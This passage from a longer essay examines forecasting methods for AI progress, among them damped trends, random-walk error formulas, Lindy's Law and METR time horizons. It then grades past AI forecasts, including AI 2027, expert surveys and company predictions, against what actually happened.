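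### Damped trends

Methods that extended a straight line did badly at long range in the first competition, usually because they overshot. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a small change. Let S be the estimated current level of the series, T its estimated trend per step, and φ a number between 0 and 1. The forecast m steps ahead is

S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) · T

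If φ is 1, every step adds the full trend and the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.9, the first step adds 90% of the trend, the next 81%, and so on. The forecast levels off at S + T · φ/(1 − φ), which is nine steps' worth of growth above the current level. The method estimates φ separately for each series by choosing the value that would have given the best one-step forecasts in the past.

Gardner and McKenzie tested the change on the 1,001 series. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual value.

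| Steps ahead | Straight line | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |

Damping the trend cut the average error of forecasts 12 steps ahead by about a sixth. The median error over all horizons fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so avoiding a few very bad forecasts probably accounted for much of the gain.

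The damped trend has done well in many tests since, but nobody knows exactly why. Gardner and McKenzie write in *Damped trend Modelling* that they "still have no compelling rationale" for it. Without one, it's hard to tell whether damping would work on a series of AI results.

Damping may matter less when a trend is strong. Gardner and McKenzie also looked at a sample of 111 series, in which most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. Their method damped only about 20% of the yearly series, and across all the yearly series it was about as accurate as a straight line. METR's time horizons have a strong trend too, so a fitted φ might well be close to 1, which would mean little damping.

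However, the straight lines in these tests were straight in ordinary units, such as dollars of sales, whereas METR's is straight on a logarithmic scale, which makes it a much bolder forecast. In Gardner and McKenzie's formula, growth becomes exponential only when φ is above 1, and they call this "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. In *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, a section of their online OTexts textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos leave out methods whose trend multiplies the series instead of adding to it, because such methods "tend to produce poor forecasts".

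Damping can still be applied to the logarithm of the time horizon. For example, a horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months reaches a working month (167 hours) after 13.5 months without damping. If damping is applied in four-month steps with φ at 0.9, this takes 18 months, and the horizon eventually levels off at about 8,200 hours. With φ at 0.8, it takes 33 months, and the horizon levels off at 256 hours. Both values of φ are within the usual range, which *7.2 Trend methods* gives as 0.8 to 0.98.

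But these figures depend on the length of a step. If φ is 0.9 per month instead of per four months, the horizon levels off at 76 hours and never reaches a working month. The obvious step for monthly sales is a month, but AI models come out at irregular intervals, so the forecaster has to choose the step.

### When to distrust a trend

In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) deduce a checklist of 28 guidelines from the rule that forecasters should be conservative. By this they mean that a forecast should agree with what people already know about the situation and about forecasting methods, not that it should always predict little change. They then searched for experimental evidence, and 102 of the 105 relevant papers supported the guidelines. Four of the guidelines describe when to modify a trend, usually by damping it.

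One reason to damp a trend is that the series is variable or unstable. Damping reduced errors by 12% on average in eight papers that tested it on such series. AI time horizons have risen for seven years without a long interruption, but the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, and the estimate for any single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two. This mixed record would justify some damping, though not a lot.

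Forecasters should also be suspicious when a trend conflicts with its causes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking at least three experts whether the known causes push the series up or down. If the answer contradicts the trend, they recommend ignoring the trend. Doing so reduced errors by 31% on average. AI progress shows no such conflict at present, because computing power, algorithms and spending are all still pushing performance up. If funding collapsed, forecasters should stop extending the curve immediately, without waiting for new models to fall below it.

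Forecasters should also damp a trend when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. METR's data start in 2019, so a forecast for 2028 that uses the whole record doesn't need damping for this reason. The faster trend is less than three years old, so a forecast that extends it beyond about 2029 does. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest averaging the trend with those of similar series. In a study of new medicines, this cut the error of first-year sales forecasts by 43% when only 13 weeks of sales were available. It's less clear which series are similar enough to use for AI, as nearly all other technologies have improved much more slowly.

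The last condition is that the recent and long-term trends point in different directions. AI's trends both point up, so the condition isn't strictly met. But the recent trend is nearly twice as fast, and the same reasoning suggests assuming that it will gradually slow towards the long-run rate. A month-long horizon would then arrive between summer 2027 and spring 2028. Armstrong and colleagues found no experiments that tested this guideline.

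Another guideline is to use the longest relevant series, because a forecaster can largely determine the forecast by choosing the starting date. Armstrong and colleagues cite a model of birth rates that predicted a rise when it used five years of data and a fall when it used 30. For AI, the doubling time differs by three months depending on whether the series starts in 2019 or 2024.

They make an exception for Moore's law, which they describe as computer performance doubling roughly every two years. It had held for half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist, so they thought predicting a slowdown would not be conservative. A defender of AI forecasts might claim the same exception, but METR's record is far shorter. The exception for Moore's law also dates from 2015, about ten years after clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially, which shows how easily a general belief in steady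 progress can hide the end of a particular trend.

Other forecasting researchers accept much of the advice but object to treating it as a rule. Fildes and Petropoulos (2014), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, say that the advice suits the average situation and that no extrapolation method works for every problem. Gardner (2015) objects that the advice leaves the timing and amount of damping to subjective judgment, and recommends a more objective approach.

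A forecast can break many of the checklist's rules and still be right, particularly when it relies on a well-understood physical cause. In 2007 Green and Armstrong found that the UN's climate panel had violated 72 of 89 forecasting principles when it predicted dangerous warming, and in 2015 Armstrong and colleagues still called its methods invalid. The world has continued to warm. AI forecasts have no comparable physical theory behind them, so the rules deserve more weight in their case.

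### Sixty technologies that got cheaper

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws of progress on cost records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The records covered 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means they picked different dates in the past, forecast later costs using only the data up to each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

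Two laws forecast costs best in the comparison by Nagy and colleagues. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever produced. In the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law was slightly more accurate. A more complicated law that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

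The two laws perform alike for a simple reason. Suppose that cost falls as e^(−μt) while total production x grows as e^(gt). Then t equals ln(x)/g, apart from a constant, and substituting this into the cost gives

cost ∝ x^(−μ/g)

which is Wright's law. As long as production grows exponentially, the data can't show whether time or production drives the improvement. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law makes a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

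AI forecasters face the same problem if they predict progress from training compute instead of time. Time and compute explain past progress about equally well because compute has grown exponentially too. The two forecasts will differ only once the growth rate of compute changes, and that is when knowing which one is right would be most useful.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the simpler law and asked how large its errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

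y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, the log cost changes by the average rate μ plus a random shock n, whose typical size is K. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead. This method differs from drawing a line through all the points, because a shock moves every later value. If an unusually good year makes solar panels 10% cheaper, the forecaster doesn't expect the price to return to the old line.

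Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic. At longer range, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there was less data to test this. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break but conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

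Farmer and Lafond's study is the best general evidence for extending exponentials, but its choice of technologies makes that evidence look stronger than it is. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, dropping nuclear electricity, crude oil and 11 others. A forecaster in 1975 would not have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond say that removing various data made little difference to their results, but the series that stopped improving are the ones that matter to a critic of extrapolation. The study is also about costs, not the difficulty of tasks, which is what METR measures.

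### How fast the error grows

The random walk gives a formula for the size of the forecast error. Let E be the error in log cost, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of yearly changes in the data (one less than the number of yearly values). On average,

(E/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate every year. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate of progress, which has a larger effect on longer forecasts. The fraction in front accounts for the difficulty of estimating K from a few data points. The formula applies only when m is above 3.

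Six yearly values contain five yearly changes. For a forecast one year ahead, the formula gives

(4/2) · (1 + 1/5) = 2.4

and for six years ahead

(4/2) · (6 + 36/5) = 26.4

The square root gives a typical error of 1.5 times K after one year and 5.1 times K after six. With 17 yearly values, these errors fall to 1.1 and 3.1 times K. A longer record helps most with the longer forecast, because more than half of that forecast's squared error comes from not knowing the rate.

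The typical errors Farmer and Lafond observed were about 1.4 times as large as the formula predicts (about twice as large when squared), because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

The practical effect of the error depends on K. The next table shows the formula's results for three of the technologies, again using six yearly values and without that correction.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | K | Typical error after 1 year | After 6 years |
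|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 3.6-fold | 71-fold |

Faster progress generally came with larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate μ. For a fast technology, the two can be compared directly, and the error turns into a delay or an advance of

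5.1 · 0.76 ≈ 3.9 years

for a six-year forecast, however fast the progress is. Rapid growth makes a milestone seem close, but it doesn't make its date much more certain.

If AI followed the same pattern as other technologies, METR's published interval would be much too narrow. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues had data from 2019 on, or about six yearly changes, and forecast that AI would reach a month-long horizon in a little over four years. For a forecast four years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 3.3 · 0.76, or about two and a half years, but their 80% interval extended only about a year on either side. They warned that the interval did not account for possible changes in the trend.

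Applying the pattern to AI is itself an extrapolation. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling 2.3-fold a year, while the AI time horizons METR measures have grown roughly three- to eightfold a year. AI progress may be steadier than the pattern implies for something improving this fast, but seven years of data aren't enough to establish that.

### Trends compared with judgment

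Forecasters can ask experts instead of extending a trend. Farmer and Lafond think both methods should be used together, but note that experts can share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the outcome. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were about a third of the actual cost.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with those of informed laypeople and with simple extrapolations of current trends. According to a summary by Makridakis and colleagues, most experts were no more accurate than the laypeople or the extrapolations, and they found it hard to change their minds when new evidence arrived. Tetlock's experts mostly forecast political and economic events, so his findings are weaker evidence about engineers who forecast their own field.

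*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine Technology Review predicted. It rates the predictions as poor, and suggests that the magazine may have paid too much attention to scientific advances and that tracking how fast technologies improve might work better. This idea is reasonable, but the poor record of one set of expert picks doesn't show that extending trends would have done well on the same questions.

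People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by feel. Often two thirds of the participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

One way to underestimate exponential growth is to repeat the last increase instead of the last multiplication. Suppose a time horizon has gone from 8 hours to 16 in four months. Someone who adds 8 hours every four months expects 64 hours after two years. If the doubling continues, the horizon will be 1,024 hours, 16 times as long.

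So the feeling that a forecast is absurdly high is weak evidence against it. The experiment doesn't support the forecast either, because Wagenaar and Sagaria designed their series to be exponential, and real series often stop growing that way. People who extended every trend too cautiously might have done rather well in the first M-competition.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Astral Codex Ten gives the AI trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. That figure comes from Lindy's Law, the rule for trends of unknown cause, and follows from a single assumption.

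Say a trend will last L years in total, and a forecaster comes across it when it is a years old. If the forecaster arrives at a random moment, the fraction a/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if L is below a + x, which is the same as saying that a/L is above a/(a + x). The probability of this is

1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

A trend that began in 2019 and is now seven years old has a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years. For a trend of any age, the chance that it ends before its age doubles is exactly 50%, so the median trend lasts as long again as it already has. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long trends. Astral Codex Ten's phrase "on average" is therefore correct only for the median.

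The essay illustrates the rule with a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. A passing visitor is very unlikely to see it erupt in the next hour. This argument works because the timing of the visit has nothing to do with the geyser. But people look at METR's chart because AI has become impressive, so they aren't seeing the trend at a random point in its life. If people notice such trends only in the second half of their lives, the chance that this one ends within two years doubles to 44%. If they notice them only in the first half, this one must last at least another seven years, so the chance is zero. We don't know which of these is closer to the truth.

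The starting date matters just as much. The essay mentions 2017 as an alternative, which lowers the 22% to 18%. Counting from AlexNet's victory in 2012 gives 12.5%, and counting from the beginning of Kurzweil's computing trend in 1900 gives less than 2%. Counting from the change of pace in 2024 gives about 44%. Each date is defensible, depending on what "the trend" means, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

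Finally, forecasters do know something about the causes of the trend. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend an even chance of lasting another seven years. If that required training compute to keep growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have to reach about 37,000 times its present level, and nobody has explained how companies could pay for this. The rule also gives a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within a year, which may be too high because companies have already begun to build data centres that will supply more compute by then.

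The rule is more useful as a way to decide how much to damp a forecast. If growth stops when the trend ends, the expected number of doublings over x years is

r · a · ln(1 + x/a)

where r is the present number of doublings a year. At three doublings a year, an undamped forecast has six doublings in two years. For a seven-year-old trend the formula gives 5.3, and for one that is two and a half years old it gives 4.4. Gardner and McKenzie's formula with φ at 0.9 per four months gives 4.2. Two quite different methods thus recommend similar damping for a trend that began in 2024.

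### What a careful forecast should state

A forecast drawn as a single line ending at a date leaves out most of what forecasting research has found. A careful forecast would show several curves, including at least one that slows down, and give the value of each at a date when people can check it. The table does this for the 50% time horizon, starting from METR's figure of 16 hours in May 2026. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

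| Curve | May 2027 | May 2028 | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 167 hours | 6,600 hours | May 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | Summer 2027 |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 87 hours | 298 hours | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 53 hours | 172 hours | Spring 2028 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 62 hours | 124 hours | Early 2029 |
| Levels off at 167 hours | 77 hours | 146 hours | Never |

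The forecaster should also give a probability for each curve. These probabilities will rest largely on judgment, because all of the curves fit the past data about equally well. Each curve needs its own margin of error that widens with time at least as fast as the error in the random walk.

A forecast should also state the conditions for continued growth. For the four-month doubling, one condition might be that training compute keeps growing at least fourfold a year. If compute grows only twofold in 2027, the forecaster should revise the forecast even if the latest models still fit the trend.

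The check has to come late enough to tell the curves apart. In May 2027 the highest and lowest values in the table differ by a factor of only about three, so almost any result would fit several curves. By May 2028 the accelerating curve and the four-month doubling should be well above the other four, but METR could tell them apart only if it had enough tasks that take people hundreds of hours, and it would have to start building those now.

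## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress gave a number and a date, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Forecasts of general AI go back much further, and the well-known ones whose dates have passed predicted it too early.

### A math benchmark in 2021

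In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks. As he explains in *AI forecasting two years in*, they forecast scores for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school math competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and that many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. By the end of that month Google's Minerva had reached 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had predicted for 2025.

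The forecasters expected a gain of about 0.7 in log odds, the scale METR uses for success rates. The actual gain was 2.6, nearly four times as large.

They had little trend to extrapolate because MATH was only a few months old. *AI forecasting one year in* suggests that they could have looked at how quickly models had improved on other new benchmarks. On Lambada, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. One such example doesn't justify a forecast of 50% on MATH, but it seems a mistake to have been nearly certain that scores would stay below 20%.

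Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023, made after this surprise, were much better. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell at the 66th. One result was slightly below his median and the other slightly above it, as we'd expect from a good forecaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mistakenly cites these percentiles as further evidence of underestimation.

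### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records on political and economic questions) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

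A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question isn't enough to show that either group is bad at forecasting, but the two groups ranked in the same order in the institute's later panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. The superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress and the AI experts came closer, but all three groups underestimated it.

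Todd had joined the panel in August 2025, so he could grade himself too. The table gives some of the forecasts in his review.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in spring 2026 |
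| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had not expected 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 seemed on track. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high.

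He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one, but progress never returned towards the old trend. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. After he corrected both mistakes in late 2025, his forecasts improved.

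His first mistake came from caution of the kind that forecasting research more or less recommends. Armstrong and colleagues suggest caution when a recent trend departs from a longer one. He had only a year of faster progress to go on, so I think his caution was reasonable even though it failed.

Some forecasts did not underestimate the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which people forecast scores for the end of 2025. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some afterwards.

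| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath result also confirms Todd's figure of 40%. The survey's participants had predicted that result about a year in advance, whereas Todd, who made his forecast months after they did, expected only 32% a year later.

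### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. In December 2024 it asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, though mathematicians may need years to check the solution. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has also been reported.

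If either proof stands, the researchers were badly wrong, though a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance of a solution within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives about 4% for the 21 months from the survey to OpenAI's claim. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

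The surveys are less informative about general AI, because the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the median was 2116. An AI that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It is too early to check these forecasts, but a 69-year gap between answers to almost the same question is a good reason not to rely on either date.

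### METR's trend line after a year

METR's trend line is the best test of extrapolation itself, because Kwa and colleagues published it in March 2025 and several frontier models have come out since. The table's projections start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, which had a 50% horizon of about one hour. One projection uses their long-run doubling time of about seven months, and the other uses the faster one of about four months, which they trusted less. All the measured values come from METR's enlarged set of tasks.

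| Model | Released | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | At least 16 hours |

Ge and colleagues' S-curve failed within days. By April 2026 the seven-month line was too low by a factor of about four, and the four-month line was too low by a factor of about 1.6, which is within METR's usual margin of error.

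Some people had preferred the faster trend from the beginning. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* describes how the AI Futures Project argued for it in April 2025, a few days before the time horizons of OpenAI's newest models matched it. A few days is too short to test a trend, but the faster one also did better over the following year.

This result supports extrapolation over a short distance. Later models raised the horizon from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. Reaching a working month would take another 3.4 doublings, so the forecast of a month-long horizon extends the trend almost as far again as it has been tested.

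### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

A scenario describes a sequence of events, so a grader can check their order as well as their speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In AI 2027, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third.

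Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The details varied a lot:

- They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- They had predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their forecasting model. But it grew only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

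The second number for time horizons is fairer because it compares reality with what readers saw in April 2025. The overall score is 58–66% when averaged by category, but the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower figures, which counts in their favour.

By August 2026 the score had risen, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the increase is real. Todd notes that in AI 2027 the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the group had also dropped some old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, the SWE-bench prediction, was among their worst, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

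*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists misses that are harder to express as a pace. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not done so. Leading companies had not secured their systems against professional cybercriminals. The largest numerical error was in how much the public cares about AI, which had not increased in the survey the group chose to measure it.

The group uses the pace to adjust its forecast. If an event happens t months into the scenario, it should really happen after

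t / pace

The scenario's rapid takeoff, in which AI systems automate coding and then develop superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 75%, after 28 months, in August 2027. The calculation assumes that the remaining events will be late by the same proportion as the first ones. That is a big assumption, because the early predictions were about revenue and benchmark scores, and the later ones are about AI systems taking over AI research.

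The forecasters have also changed their dates often. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August 2026 he moved it to November 2027. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but if a group has published dates from 2027 into the 2030s, at least one of its forecasts will probably turn out to be right, so a fair grader has to decide in advance which version counts.

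Others had also expected less than METR reported. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which would be correct only if the true speedup were at the very bottom of METR's range.

Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast of this type in 2021, a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it mostly right. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear. The record is impressive for a forecast written before ChatGPT, though the reviewer also contributed to AI 2027.

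### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, four of them as failures. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. The other two failed predictions came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

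Todd is kinder to company leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A six-month prediction that takes 18 months to come true is off by a factor of three. The resulting 12-month delay does little harm, but the same factor would turn a forecast of general AI in three years into one of nine years.

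The most important prediction by a company is still open. Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI, with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for committing to a date, but puts the chance at about 6% and says it would have been better if the company had also made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The 6% forecast will have an excellent Brier score of 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, and a score of 0.88 if it does.

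Vaguer warnings can't be scored. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as saying in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of an enormous disaster within six months. He didn't give a number, so if no such disaster happens by May 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong or lucky.

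Several early AI researchers made predictions about general AI that did not come true. Herbert Simon, whose ten-year predictions of 1957 had not yet come true, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. None of them had fitted a curve to measurements, so their errors are better evidence about expert judgment than about extrapolation. But they knew the field as well as anyone, and a forecaster who now predicts general AI from an overall impression of recent progress is using much the same method.

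### Small effects on jobs and output

Most members of the forecasting panel, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

This was an easy forecast, since the same prediction would have been right about most new technologies in most years. AI revenue is also still small. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is about 0.1% of world output. That revenue could have doubled without visibly changing economic growth.

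Still, the forecast is useful evidence about the step from benchmarks to general ability. Test scores rose much faster than the panel expected, but the economic effects were no larger than expected. Someone who knew every benchmark result in advance could easily have overestimated the disruption. If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will pass 1% of world output in a little over two years, and a prediction of small effects will then be put to a much harder test.

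### Many forecasts, few independent tests

Todd's review and the AI 2027 grading cover dozens of numbers, but most of them depend on the same thing, which is how fast AI progressed after 2024. Someone who underestimated that would have been too low on math, coding and time horizons together. If the errors of n forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the forecasts are worth only

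n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Even a thousand such forecasts would be worth no more than two. The record since 2021 is therefore good evidence that many people underestimated this particular period, and weak evidence that they will underestimate the next one.

Graders also choose which forecasts to count and how to read them. AI Forecast Ledger marks Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated a similar passage in AI 2027, about coding agents that function more like employees, as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's Claude Code. Both judgments are defensible, because neither prediction stated what would count as success. The Ledger deliberately collects the highest-profile predictions, which are likely to be among the least cautious, so its hit rate of one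 in five doesn't measure how reliable AI forecasters are in general.

Kurzweil's 2001 computing curve is one of the very few long-range forecasts that can be checked. It implied that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, can do about 8 · 10^13 ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, or 5 · 10^13 per $1,000. That is 200 times below the forecast for 2023, and about the level the curve gave for 2015. The card is about eight times faster at the less precise 8-bit calculations that many AI programs use, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of 25 and puts the card between four and five years behind the forecast.

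An error of four to seven years over 22 years is respectable, and much smaller than Simon's or Good's. But Kurzweil forecast a quantity that means the same thing at every point on the curve, and anyone can check it by looking up a graphics card. Nobody has yet checked a forecast that far ahead based on METR's time horizons, which researchers have only measured since 2025.
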